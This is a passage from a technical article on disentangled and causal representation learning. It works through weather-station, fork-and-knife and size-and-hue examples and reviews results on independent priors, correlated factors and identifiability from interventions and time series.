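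Their theorem gives two conditions under which such parameters exist. The order of the observations within a group must not matter, and once we know the altitudes of some stations, the altitude of another station must not help us predict the temperatures of the first ones. The second condition is plausible here, because the extra altitude gives information only about θ. The reverse condition fails, because when we estimate altitudes from temperatures, another station's temperature gives information about how widely altitudes vary in that country, and so about whether the slope is nearer −141 or −97. This asymmetry can reveal which variable is the cause. Guo and colleagues proved the theorem for variables with a limited number of categories and expected it to hold for continuous ones such as altitude.

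### A graph with no arrows

Altitude and temperature are statistically dependent in the weather example, even though the mechanisms are independent in these senses. Their correlation in the first country is −0.96, so a code that recovered both would have a total correlation of ½ ln 11.56 ≈ 1.22 nats.

The two kinds of independence coincide when no variable has a parent. Each term P(xᵢ|paᵢ) then reduces to P(xᵢ), so the causal factorisation becomes the product of separate distributions that defines statistical independence. This happens in the original square-drawing program, which chooses position, size and hue separately, so its causal graph has no arrows. Schölkopf and colleagues say that much of the existing work on disentanglement, including the beta-VAE and FactorVAE, focuses on independent factors, which they describe as "the special case where the causal graph is trivial".

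If the program makes large squares mostly red, its graph gains an arrow from size to hue, and the factorisation becomes P(size) P(hue|size), multiplied by the terms for position. This factorisation is still disentangled in the causal sense, because we could make large squares rarer without changing the rule that chooses a hue for each size.

However, statistical independence does not prove that the graph has no arrows. Suppose X is the result of a fair coin toss, and a second fair coin determines whether Y copies X or reverses it. Y is then independent of X, although the assignment for Y uses X. If the second coin became biased, X and Y would become dependent.

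Schölkopf recalls discussions with Yoshua Bengio, who wanted to use deep learning to disentangle the factors of variation in data. Schölkopf argued that "this is a causal question", and writes that their opinions have since converged. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen later remarked that machine-learning researchers sometimes loosely equate disentanglement with statistical independence. A causal, or disentangled, factorisation only describes how to write the distribution of variables that someone has already chosen. It gives no procedure for extracting those variables from pictures.

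### Finding the graph

Even when the variables are known, passive observations may not determine the causal graph. The graphs A → T → S, A ← T ← S and A ← T → S all imply that altitude and snow are independent given temperature. They have no other testable consequence, so they form a Markov equivalence class, whose members cannot be distinguished by tests of conditional independence. A graph in which altitude and snow both caused temperature could be distinguished from these, because altitude and snow would be independent but would become dependent given temperature. The number of possible graphs also grows fast with the number of variables. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give 29,281 graphs without cycles for five variables and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

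With only two variables, conditional independence gives no help at all, so researchers add assumptions about the functions. One common choice is the additive noise model, Y = f(X) + V, with V independent of X. If this model holds in one direction, it generally cannot hold in the other. The notable exception is a linear function with Gaussian variables, which is exactly the weather example. Within the first country, the rule

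A = 2,195 − 141T + noise

fits the data as well as the true one, with noise that is independent of T. Both factorisations also need five numbers, so counting parameters does not favour either. The causal direction becomes visible only when we compare the two countries and see which rule stays the same. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) likens such differences between groups to interventions, because the groups share one causal graph while their mechanisms vary.

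Inference based on algorithmic information also requires assumptions. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out that the algorithmic Markov condition by itself identifies only an equivalence class. To find the true direction by choosing the factorisation with the shortest total description, one must also assume that the mechanisms are independent.

### Is the principle true?

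Janzing and Schölkopf treat the independence of mechanisms as a first principle. They considered arguing that similar mechanisms must have a common origin, which would itself be a causal link, but rejected this argument as circular within their theory. They acknowledge that the principle can fail for a given set of variables. For example, two machines may produce the same string because one engineer designed both. If no graph makes the mechanisms independent, they advise rejecting every graph and looking for a hidden common cause, selection bias or a causal cycle.

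Semi-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples to improve a predictor, provides some indirect evidence for the principle. If X causes Y and the mechanisms are independent, extra examples of X alone should not help to predict Y, because P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X). Unlabelled examples may help when the task is to predict a cause from its effect. Schölkopf reports that he and his colleagues made this prediction and then found support for it in a meta-analysis of published benchmark results. The meta-analysis tests one consequence of the principle, but does not show how often mechanisms are independent in general.

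### Which variables?

So far we have assumed that altitude, temperature and snow cover are the right variables to use. Averages can make poor causal variables. Two places may have the same average annual temperature but very different amounts of snow, because one has mild seasons and the other has hot summers and freezing winters. Setting the annual average to 8 degrees therefore has no definite effect on snow, because the effect depends on which months change. Replacing the average with separate summer and winter temperatures might solve the problem for snow but not for the date of the last frost.

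Schölkopf notes that a simple structural causal model summarises a more detailed physical process, and that one can derive such a model only if suitable high-level variables exist. He thinks this is "probably the exception rather than the rule". Schölkopf and colleagues add that the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible. Choosing that level is even harder with images, because the variables have to be learned from the pixels.

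## What does an independent code represent when the factors are dependent?

Causal variables such as altitude and temperature are often strongly dependent, but beta-VAEs and related methods push the coordinates of a code towards independence. If the coordinates do become independent, they cannot match dependent factors one to one.

### A fork and a knife

Take the fork and knife that Schölkopf and colleagues wanted a representation to keep separate, and suppose that a collection of restaurant photographs has these (invented) proportions:

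| | Knife | No knife |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| No fork | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The obvious code has one bit for the fork and one for the knife. Each item appears in half of the photographs, so each bit has an entropy of 1 bit, which makes 2 bits in total. The entropy of the pair is only

−2(0.45 log₂ 0.45) − 2(0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 1.47 bits.

The difference, 0.53 bits, is the information that the fork gives about the knife. It is also the total correlation of the code.

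Another code keeps the fork bit but replaces the knife bit with one that is 1 when the photograph contains exactly one of the two items. A photograph with both items becomes 10, one with neither becomes 00, a fork alone becomes 11 and a knife alone becomes 01. The code loses nothing, because the two bits together still determine whether there is a knife. The new bit is 1 in 10% of the photographs with a fork and in 10% of those without, so the two bits are independent. Their entropies add up to 1.47 bits, the lowest possible total for a lossless code. Barlow's criterion and a penalty on total correlation would both favour this code over the one with a fork bit and a knife bit.

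But the new code does not separate the fork from the knife. If we start from a photograph with both items, coded 10, changing the first bit gives 00 and removes both items. Changing the second bit removes only the knife, and removing only the fork requires changing both bits. We could also have kept the knife bit and replaced the fork bit. That code is just as independent, so independence gives no reason to prefer either code.

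### Two causal explanations

At least two causal processes would produce these proportions. In one, a waiter lays half of the places. Each item is present at laid places and absent at the others, except that each is independently wrong 5.3% of the time. The two items then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90.

In the other story, the fork causes the knife. The waiter puts out a fork half of the time, then adds a knife if there is a fork and leaves it out if there is not, but does the opposite 10% of the time. As a structural causal model, this is

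fork := U₁ and knife := fork ⊕ U₂,

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. U₁ is a fair coin, and U₂ is 1 with probability 0.1.

An intervention that prevents forks from appearing would distinguish the two stories. If laying the place causes both the fork and the knife, half of the photographs would still contain a knife. If the fork causes the knife, only 10% would. Without the intervention, 10% of the photographs that have no fork contain a knife under both stories.

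The stories also give the independent code different meanings. Suppose the place is laid and someone takes the fork away. This single physical change alters one coordinate of the obvious code, which goes from 11 to 01, but both coordinates of the independent code, which goes from 10 to 01.

If the fork causes the knife, the independent code contains the noise terms U₁ and U₂. Intervening on the fork changes only the first coordinate, because the waiter's tendency to make mistakes does not depend on the fork. But if someone removes every knife, the photograph contains exactly one item when it shows a fork and none when it doesn't, so the two bits become identical and are no longer independent.

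### The reduced form

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe the general version of the second story. Let S stand for the latent causal variables and U for their independent noise terms. We can take the structural assignments in causal order and replace each parent by its own assignment until only noise terms remain. This gives the reduced form,

S = f_RF(U).

If the observation is X = g(S), then X = g(f_RF(U)). A model with independent latent variables can therefore fit the data perfectly by using the noise terms as its code and including the causal relations in its decoder. The causal variables then exist only as intermediate results inside the decoder.

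For the weather stations, the reduced form is A = U_A and T = 15 − 0.0065U_A + U_T. The code consists of the station's altitude and how warm it is for that altitude. A station at 1,000 m with an average temperature of 9.5 degrees gets the values 1,000 and +1. Raising the first coordinate by 100 m with the second fixed lowers the decoded temperature by 0.65 degrees. The Jacobian of f_RF is lower triangular (all entries above the diagonal are zero) because the noise of one variable can affect later variables in the causal order but not earlier ones.

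Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that the reduced form contains less information than the structural model, although both give the same distribution. The reduced form naturally describes changes to the noise but not interventions on the variables themselves. For example, holding every station at 12 degrees would require U_T = −3 + 0.0065U_A, which would make the two noise terms dependent.

At best, an independent code represents the noise terms U. A learner may not find even those, because recovering U is a nonlinear ICA problem, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note. To get the causal variables, it would also have to separate g from f_RF. In the weather example, temperature and the part of altitude that temperature does not predict are also independent, but they are the noise terms of the wrong graph. Simon and colleagues write dependent factors as a triangular function of independent noise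 for any ordering of the factors, so the existence of such a function is not evidence of a causal order.

Hidden common causes create a further problem, because there can be more noise terms than factors. When laying the place causes both items, there are three noise terms: the waiter's decision and a possible error for each item. The independent code has only two bits. The first combines the decision with the fork's error, and the second is 1 when exactly one of the two errors occurs. Neither bit is an item or a noise term.

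### Dependent factors that do not affect one another

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, give a name to processes like the laid place. In a "disentangled causal process", common causes C may influence the factors G₁, …, G_K, but no factor influences another:

- C := N_C
- Gᵢ := fᵢ(the common causes of Gᵢ, Nᵢ)
- X := g(G₁, …, G_K, N_X)

All the noise terms N are independent. One example is a robot that handles 3D-printed objects. If the printers can make certain shapes only in some colours, shape and colour are dependent in the robot's data, yet someone could change an object's colour without changing its shape.

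Suter and colleagues prove that the factors in such a process can be dependent but become independent once we know C. They also prove that intervening on one factor does not change the distribution of any other. In the place-setting example, the probability of a knife is 0.1 when we observe no fork, but 0.5 when we remove the fork ourselves.

A third result allows someone who knows the factors to predict interventions from passive data:

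p(x|do(Gⱼ := gⱼ)) = the average of p(x|gⱼ, the other factors) over the usual distribution of the other factors.

To predict what photographs would look like with all the forks removed, we would mix equal numbers of photographs with only a knife and photographs with neither item. If we instead selected the photographs without a fork, 10% would have only a knife and 90% would have neither item.

"Disentangled" here describes the process that generates the data, and is used more narrowly than in "disentangled factorisation". The weather model has a disentangled factorisation, but it is not a disentangled causal process because altitude affects temperature. Suter and colleagues allow several coordinates per factor, but say that a code would ideally correspond one to one with the factors. The coordinates of such a code are dependent whenever the common causes make the factors dependent.

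### Can labels overcome an independent prior?

Labels for the true factors might seem to solve the problem, since training could simply reward the encoder for matching them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, proved that an independent prior can still favour an entangled encoder. They consider the loss

L = L_gen + λL_sup.

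L_gen is the KL divergence between two joint distributions of pictures and codes. One comes from encoding real pictures, and the other from drawing codes from the prior and decoding them. L_gen equals the VAE's negative ELBO plus a constant. L_sup is the error when the codes are taken as predictions of the labels, and λ is its weight.

Take any disentangled encoder. Let b* be its label error, and let a be the lowest L_gen that it can reach with any generator. Let b be the lowest label error among models with L_gen = 0. The proof then has four steps:

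1. The factors are dependent, so the coordinates of the disentangled encoder are dependent too.
2. The prior's coordinates are independent, so no generator can make the two joint distributions equal. Therefore a > 0.
3. Any model with L_gen = 0 must be entangled. The best of these has a total loss of λb.
4. The disentangled encoder has a total loss of at least a + λb*. The entangled model therefore wins if b ≤ b*, or if λ < a/(b − b*).

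In the photograph example, let the code consist of two bits, with whichever independent prior fits it best. The obvious code has no label error, but its L_gen is at least 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats. The independent code has L_gen = 0, but it is entangled. Its second bit disagrees with the knife label half of the time, so its squared label error is 0.5. The independent code therefore has the lower total loss if 0.5λ < 0.37, or λ < 0.74.

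A large enough λ would therefore select the disentangled code. Shen and colleagues respond that nobody can estimate the threshold in real applications, and that a very large λ makes the generative model hard to train. Their proposition also assumes that any arrow in the causal graph makes some factors dependent. This is usually true, but the example of the two fair coins showed an exception. The proof requires the factors to be dependent, whatever the cause.

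In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) independently proved a similar result about likelihood. If the factors are dependent and the prior is independent, a disentangled model cannot reach the best possible likelihood, but some entangled model can. The disentangled model falls short because it generates rare combinations of factors too often. If it used separate bits for the fork and knife, half of its photographs would contain exactly one of the two, compared with 10% of the real ones.

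Shen and colleagues compared a beta-VAE trained with labels against their own method, DEAR, on pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. DEAR replaces the independent prior with a learned structural causal model and needs at least a causal ordering of the factors. In the beta-VAE, changing the coordinate for the pendulum's angle also changed the length of the shadow, and changing the coordinate for the shadow's length also moved the pendulum. On CelebA, the beta-VAE's coordinate for smiling also opened the mouth. In DEAR, each of these coordinates changed only its own factor. With DEAR, a user could also intervene on the smile and have the mouth open as a consequence, through the causal model.

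These comparisons relied on looking at generated pictures. DEAR also used adversarial training and received information about the causal graph, so the prior may not fully explain the difference from the beta-VAE.

### Training on correlated factors

Träuble and colleagues carried out the largest test of how existing methods handle dependent factors. They chose one pair of factors in a dataset, c₁ and c₂, and sampled training pictures with probability proportional to

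exp[−(c₁ − αc₂)²/(2σ²)],

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. All other factors remained independent and evenly distributed. A small σ gives a strong correlation. With each factor scaled to run from 0 to 1, they used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for evenly spaced values. At σ = 0.2, the smallest object combined with the largest viewing angle is about 270,000 times less likely than a matching combination.

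They trained the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, with six settings and five random seeds each, which gave 180 models for every dataset and correlation strength. Three datasets had four strengths (including no correlation) and two had two, for a total of 2,880 unsupervised models. Another 1,380 models learned from paired pictures, bringing the total to 4,260.

To measure how far two factors shared coordinates, they trained decision trees to predict each factor from the code and recorded each coordinate's importance. They linked factors to the coordinates that helped to predict them, and scored the pair by the highest importance threshold at which the two factors were still connected. A high score means that the factors are hard to separate. The table gives average scores for the correlated pair.

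| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D, two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Shapes3D, object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Shapes3D, object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – |

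On Shapes3D, the median score for the other pairs was between 0.07 and 0.10, so the correlated pair stood out clearly. The effect on dSprites and MPI3D was in the same direction but much smaller.

On Shapes3D, models trained on strongly correlated factors typically used two coordinates for the correlated pair. Size and viewing angle increased together along one coordinate and changed in opposite directions along the other. These coordinates correspond to the "size plus hue" and "size minus hue" mixtures from the start. Principal component analysis would also produce them for two equally variable factors. Träuble and colleagues relate this result to the proof by Rolínek and colleagues that VAEs tend towards such directions. If so, the models' independent coordinates were not even the noise terms of a plausible causal model.

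The models still handled combinations of factors that were absent from the training data. In one model that Träuble and colleagues examined closely, the codes for large objects at small viewing angles extended the pattern formed by the training pictures, and the decoder reconstructed these new combinations. The two coordinates together contained the information about size and viewing angle, but their axes were rotated relative to those factors.

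That explains why a small number of labels could undo much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues used the labels to find the two mixed coordinates and fitted a linear regression from them to the true factors. For size and viewing angle at σ = 0.2, 100 labels reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels reduced it from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the score for uncorrelated pairs. Linear regression could fail for factors with no natural order, such as colour, but a small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16.

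Training on pairs of pictures worked without labels. The two pictures in each pair differed in one factor, but the training data did not identify which. The training method estimated which coordinate had changed and forced the others to be equal. A code that stores "size plus angle" and "size minus angle" does badly under this rule, because changing only the size changes both coordinates. The resulting models often had perfect DCI scores at every correlation strength. They did so even though Träuble and colleagues kept the correlation within the pairs, so when one of the correlated factors changed, it usually changed only slightly.

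Later evidence is more limited. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) tested a method with no independence penalty on versions of Shapes3D with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors. Over three random seeds, the average DCI score was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with it, and the FactorVAE score stayed above 0.92. The appendix describes the dependence both as a correlation of 0.1 and as σ = 0.1, which would be very different strengths. It also reports only scores averaged over all factors, which may hide mixing within a correlated pair. The result is therefore encouraging, but it is not a replication of the earlier study.

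### The cost of removing correlation

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, calculated how much requiring independence weakens the match between a code and its true factors when those factors are known. They considered all invertible linear transformations of a code and scored each by summing the covariance between each standardised coordinate and its own factor. They proved that the best code with uncorrelated coordinates cannot score higher than the best code without that restriction. For Gaussian variables, uncorrelated coordinates are also independent.

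Suppose size and hue are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, the same as the correlation between the fork and the knife. We can then calculate how several codes compare, assuming each contains all the information about size and hue.

| Code | Correlation between coordinates | First coordinate with size | Second coordinate with hue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and hue | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
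| Best uncorrelated code | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| Size, and hue after subtracting what size predicts | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Size plus hue, and hue minus size | 0 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| Each factor after subtracting what the other predicts | −0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The third row contains the noise terms if size causes hue, and the fourth is the kind of mixture Träuble and colleagues found. Even in the best uncorrelated code, each coordinate has a correlation of 0.45 with the wrong factor.

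In the last row, each coordinate must be uncorrelated with the other factor. Łazęcka and Szczurek proved that this requirement never gives a higher total than the best uncorrelated code, even though it sounds like a natural definition of separation. It removes the information that the factors share from both coordinates, so each measures its own factor less well. Their theorem concerns linear transformations, and choosing among these requires labels, so it describes the best case rather than what unsupervised training will find.

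### The case for independent codes

Noise terms can be a useful target. Schölkopf and colleagues propose a network with three stages: an encoder that computes the noise terms, a middle part that applies the structural assignments to obtain the causal variables, and a decoder that generates the image. An independent code is the right output for the first stage. If the causal graph is known, its arrows can determine the connections in the middle part. Otherwise the middle part may merge with the decoder, in which case the causal variables have no separate place in the network.

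Independent coordinates are also easy to recombine. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen discuss replacing some noise terms of one picture with those of another and checking whether the result still looks real. Taking each bit of the independent code from a different photograph reproduces the original proportions exactly, whereas doing the same with the fork and knife bits would leave half of the photographs with a single item. The "exactly one item" bit is also good for detecting unusual places, just as the second noise term in the weather model identifies stations that are unusually warm for their altitude.

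An independent prior also does not guarantee an entangled code. The propositions describe the best solutions of idealised objectives, and other things affect training, such as the encoder's diagonal noise. The advantage of mixing the factors shrinks quickly as their correlation falls. For Gaussian factors, total correlation is 0.51 nats at a correlation of 0.8, 0.09 nats at 0.4 and 0.02 nats at 0.2. This may be why Träuble and colleagues found that models could still separate weakly correlated factors. Their best model at σ = 0.7 did not visibly mix size and viewing angle.

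This tolerance is limited, since σ = 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2. At a correlation of about 0.4, the two correlated factors in Shapes3D were clearly entangled. The models trained on paired pictures are stronger evidence that the prior need not determine the outcome, because they encoded strongly correlated factors in separate coordinates despite an independent prior.

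## What data make causal variables recoverable?

Training on pairs of pictures can separate correlated factors because each pair contains information that single pictures lack. Causal representation learning studies what extra information is enough to recover causal variables from raw observations. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the field's aim as learning meaningful, causally related latent variables together with their causal structure. For pictures of a lamp, a pendulum and its shadow, a complete solution would find a coordinate for each variable, the arrows from the lamp and pendulum to the shadow, and the mechanisms that compute the shadow from the other two.

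### Why passive observations are not enough

As in the impossibility theorem for independent factors, a decoder can compensate for any invertible change ξ to the latent variables. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) points out that this alone makes a model unidentifiable unless something restricts its decoder and latent distribution. The impossibility theorem considered only changes that kept the factors independent, but a causal model allows dependent variables, so it lacks even this restriction. The chain rule can factorise a joint distribution in any order of its variables, so nearly every code has some graph and mechanisms that fit the data. Guaranteeing that the causal variables can be recovered therefore requires either extra data or a restriction on the decoder or the latent variables.

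### Labels for the causal variables

The most direct kind of extra data is a label for each causal variable in every training picture. CausalVAE, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a layer to the iVAE that learns a causal graph. As *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* notes, it covers only linear relations between the variables. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* proposes ICM-VAE, which allows nonlinear mechanisms but takes the graph as given. It computes each causal variable from its noise term and its parents:

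zᵢ = exp(aᵢ) εᵢ + bᵢ,

where neural networks compute aᵢ and bᵢ from the parents. The prior is a causal factorisation with the labels u added:

p(z|u) = p(z₁|pa₁, u₁) × … × p(zₙ|paₙ, uₙ).

The label uᵢ appears directly only in the term for zᵢ, which ties that coordinate to one factor. The theorem guarantees that the factors and their mechanisms can be recovered, up to order and scale, if the labels vary enough, the decoder is smooth and invertible, and there are no hidden common causes.

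The table gives DCI disentanglement scores on three simulated datasets: the pendulum scene, water flowing from a container, and a robot arm that presses coloured lights.

| Model | Pendulum | Water flow | Robot arm and lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.182 | 0.308 | 0.692 |
| iVAE | 0.483 | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| CausalVAE | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.886 |
| ICM-VAE | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.982 |

The beta-VAE had no labels, so its low scores are unsurprising. The iVAE is a fairer comparison with ICM-VAE because both used labels, but only ICM-VAE had the correct causal graph, which a user would not normally have. Each score is the median of only three runs.

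A model with a high disentanglement score can still be poor at reconstructing or generating pictures. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, reran CausalVAE on the pendulum pictures. Its coordinates were more strongly associated with the true factors than the beta-VAE's (0.74 against 0.41 on one measure), but its reconstructions were worse (0.865 against 0.986, where 1 is perfect). The pictures it generated were also much less like real ones, with a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of the difference between two sets of pictures) of 169, against 15 for the beta-VAE.

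With real photographs, even the causal graph is doubtful. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed point out that one graph in common use for CelebA makes gender a cause of open eyes. Another implies that age and gender are independent, although they were dependent in statistical tests. A hidden common cause could explain this dependence, but it would violate an assumption of the ICM-VAE theorem.

### Pairs that share most of their factors

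Labels require someone to choose and measure the variables in advance. In 2020, Locatello and other colleagues proposed weaker supervision, in which each training example is a pair of pictures that share some factors. Suppose some pairs share size and hue, and others share size and position. Size is the only factor common to both kinds of pair, so the learner can isolate it. More generally, if S and S′ are the sets of factors shared within each of two randomly chosen pairs, then S ∩ S′ = {i} must have a positive probability for every factor i.

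Causal relations complicate the method, because moving the lamp also moves the shadow. Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used pairs of pictures that show the same scene before and after an intervention. The second picture is a counterfactual, and Komanduri and colleagues explain that a counterfactual keeps the original noise terms. Moving the lamp therefore changes several causal variables but only one noise term, so the assumption that little changes can still hold for the noise. The pair also gives information about the graph by showing which variables respond to the lamp.

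Paired observations of the same subject with and without an intervention are hard to obtain outside simulations. A photographer can move a lamp and take a second picture, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

### One intervention per variable

Separate experiments do not require seeing the same case twice. One dataset might contain ordinary pictures, and another might contain different pictures taken while someone interfered with one variable. A linear example with two variables shows how such datasets can identify the variables. Let

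size := U₁ and hue := size + U₂,

where both noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. The learner sees only two sensor readings:

x₁ = size + hue and x₂ = size − hue.

In the ordinary data, x₁ and x₂ have variances 5 and 1, and their covariance is −1. The learner could treat the readings themselves as causal variables, with x₁ := noise and x₂ := −0.2x₁ + noise. This model fits the data perfectly, and so does a similar model for any other two linearly independent combinations of the readings.

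Now suppose an experiment raises the variance of size from 1 to 4 without changing the rule for hue. Apart from constants, minus twice the log-density is

- size² + (hue − size)² before the experiment, and
- size²/4 + (hue − size)² during it.

The term for hue's mechanism cancels when we subtract, leaving ¾ size². The learner can calculate the same difference from the sensor readings, because changing coordinates adds the same constant to both expressions. The result is

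(3/16)(x₁ + x₂)².

This picks out the combination x₁ + x₂, which equals twice the size. The learner cannot recover the factor of two because the data do not determine the unit of size.

A second experiment sets hue at random, hue := U₂′, with variance one and no influence from size. Size and hue are now independent, so hue must be, up to scale, the combination of readings that is uncorrelated with x₁ + x₂ in this dataset. Both readings now have variance 2 and are uncorrelated with each other, so that combination is x₁ − x₂, which is twice the hue.

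The learner does not need to know which experiment targeted which variable. The difference between log-densities is a single square for the experiment on size. For the experiment on hue, the difference involves both variables and is not a single square. The learner can also tell that size causes hue, because changing the spread of size changes the spread of hue, whereas setting hue at random does not affect size.

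Squires and colleagues (2023) studied the general linear case with one intervention per variable. Zhang and colleagues note that in a fully linear model, even perfect interventions on single variables leave the variables' order and scale undetermined.

### Perfect and soft interventions

Komanduri and colleagues distinguish several kinds of intervention. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, which cuts it off from its parents. A perfect intervention also cuts the variable off from its parents, but the new value may be random, as in the experiment on hue. Some researchers call this a hard intervention too. A soft intervention changes the variable's mechanism but may leave the variable dependent on its parents.

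Soft interventions are often easier to carry out, but they can leave more undetermined. Suppose the second experiment only strengthens the effect of size, so that hue := 3 × size + U₂. Define a false variable c = hue + size. Then

- c = 2 × size + U₂ in the ordinary data, and
- c = 4 × size + U₂ during the soft intervention.

The first experiment changes only the spread of size, so the rule for c = size + hue stays the same. The pair (size, c) therefore satisfies every assumption that (size, hue) does, as does any pair that replaces hue with hue plus a multiple of size. Size is still identifiable, but hue can't be separated from size, its cause. A perfect intervention on hue rules out c, because it makes hue independent of size, while c = size + U₂′ still depends on size.

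*Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems* (Li, Pan and Bareinboim) lists "ancestral mixture" among the outcomes that earlier theorems guarantee. In this outcome, a variable is mixed with its direct or indirect causes.

### Nonlinear decoders

Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee for nonlinear decoders and nonlinear mechanisms. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list the conditions that it requires:

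- Each intervention changes exactly one variable and cuts it off from its parents.
- Each variable has two such interventions, with sufficiently different distributions.
- The samples within a dataset are independent of one another.
- The learner knows how many latent variables there are.

Two perfect interventions on the same variable are useful for much the same reason as the first experiment above. Let q and q̃ be the densities in the two datasets. The mechanisms of all other variables are identical, and so is the correction for the decoder, so

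log q(x) − log q̃(x) = log qᵢ(zᵢ) − log q̃ᵢ(zᵢ).

We can estimate the left-hand side from observations, and the right-hand side depends only on zᵢ. If the difference keeps changing as zᵢ changes, we can use it to identify which direction in the data corresponds to zᵢ. We are guaranteed to recover each variable only up to an invertible function.

Other results need fewer interventions but restrict the causal model. A method by Buchholz and colleagues (2023) allows a nonlinear decoder and uses one intervention per variable, but assumes linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise.

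### Sparse changes over time

In a video, the past can take the place of some interventions. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* gives the example of a tree, a remote-controlled robot and a ball, each described by its horizontal position. The tree's next position depends only on its present one. The robot's next position depends on its present one, the position of the tree it may hit and the controller's action. The ball's next position depends on the present positions of all three objects. The causal graph therefore has six arrows from present positions to next positions and one from the action to the robot's next position.

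Suppose that, given the past and the action, the positions have independent Gaussian noise with the same fixed variance. Under the theorem's conditions, any code that fits the data can then differ from the true one only by a shift and a rotation or reflection. The iVAE's guarantee fails in this case, where only the means vary. But rotations usually add arrows to the graph. If we replace the tree and ball coordinates with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, all three coordinates depend on all three previous ones. The graph then has ten arrows instead of seven, with nine between coordinates and one from the action. Among models that fit equally well, a penalty on arrows therefore favours the true variables.

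The theorem also requires that parents and children in the graph can single out each variable. This holds if every variable depends on its own past and no two variables directly affect each other in both directions. Two balls that can collide break the second condition because each can affect the other, although actions might still separate them. For example, suppose one action affects the first and second variables, another the first and third, and a third the second and third. Each variable is then the only one that some pair of actions both affect, so the actions can distinguish the variables even though none has a single target. The learner does not need to know the targets in advance.

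The experiments used simulated data with ten latent variables. With a suitable penalty, the method matched individual variables better than the baselines, most of which recovered the information but left the variables mixed together. The penalty usually helped even when the data violated one of the assumptions, though it helped less. It did not help on a time series whose dynamics varied too little.

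CITRIS, by Lippe and colleagues (2022), also uses time series, in which interventions affect some variables between steps and the learner knows which ones. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that changes along a single trajectory are neither standard interventions, because the noise is not redrawn, nor counterfactuals, because the other variables keep changing.

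### What stays the same

Yao and colleagues argue that these methods share a simpler principle. Each method assumes that some property of the latent variables stays the same across certain observations, and searches for coordinates in which that property also stays the same.

| Data | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Pairs of pictures | The exact values of the shared variables |
| One intervention per variable | The distribution of the variables that the intervention does not affect |
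| Two interventions per variable | The target of the intervention |
| Time series with interventions | The distribution of unaffected variables, given the previous time step |

The encoder must also keep enough information about the observation, or it could output a constant. Yao and colleagues derived 30 existing results as special cases of their theory, in which the learner recovers variables in blocks. If two variables always change together, the learner can separate them from the rest but not from each other. An individual variable becomes identifiable when it can be distinguished from the others by the invariances.

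The property must also fail for every coordinate that includes a variable outside the block. In the linear example, setting hue at random leaves the distribution of size unchanged, with variance 1, but it also leaves the distribution of size − 2 × hue unchanged, with variance 5. A search for a combination with an unchanged distribution could therefore return either. An experiment that also shifted the average hue would rule out the second.

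None of this requires the invariance to come from a causal intervention. Yao and colleagues conclude that finding the variables may not require causal assumptions, but finding the graph often does. In the linear example, we learned from the experiments which of size and hue causes the other. Knowing both variables up to scale would not have told us, since Gaussian data fit both directions equally well.

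### Groups, discrete variables and hidden causes

Acartürk and colleagues study what remains identifiable when interventions are soft, affect several variables at once and have unknown targets. They define the active block as the set of all variables targeted by at least one intervention. They prove that this block can be recovered as a whole, with no information from other variables mixed in, under two main conditions: the block must contain the parents of all its variables, and the effects of the interventions must together span all its dimensions.

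Suppose soft interventions change the mechanisms for a square's size and hue but never affect its position. If the conditions hold, two coordinates of the code will encode size and hue but not position, although they may mix the two. If position influenced hue, the first condition would fail.

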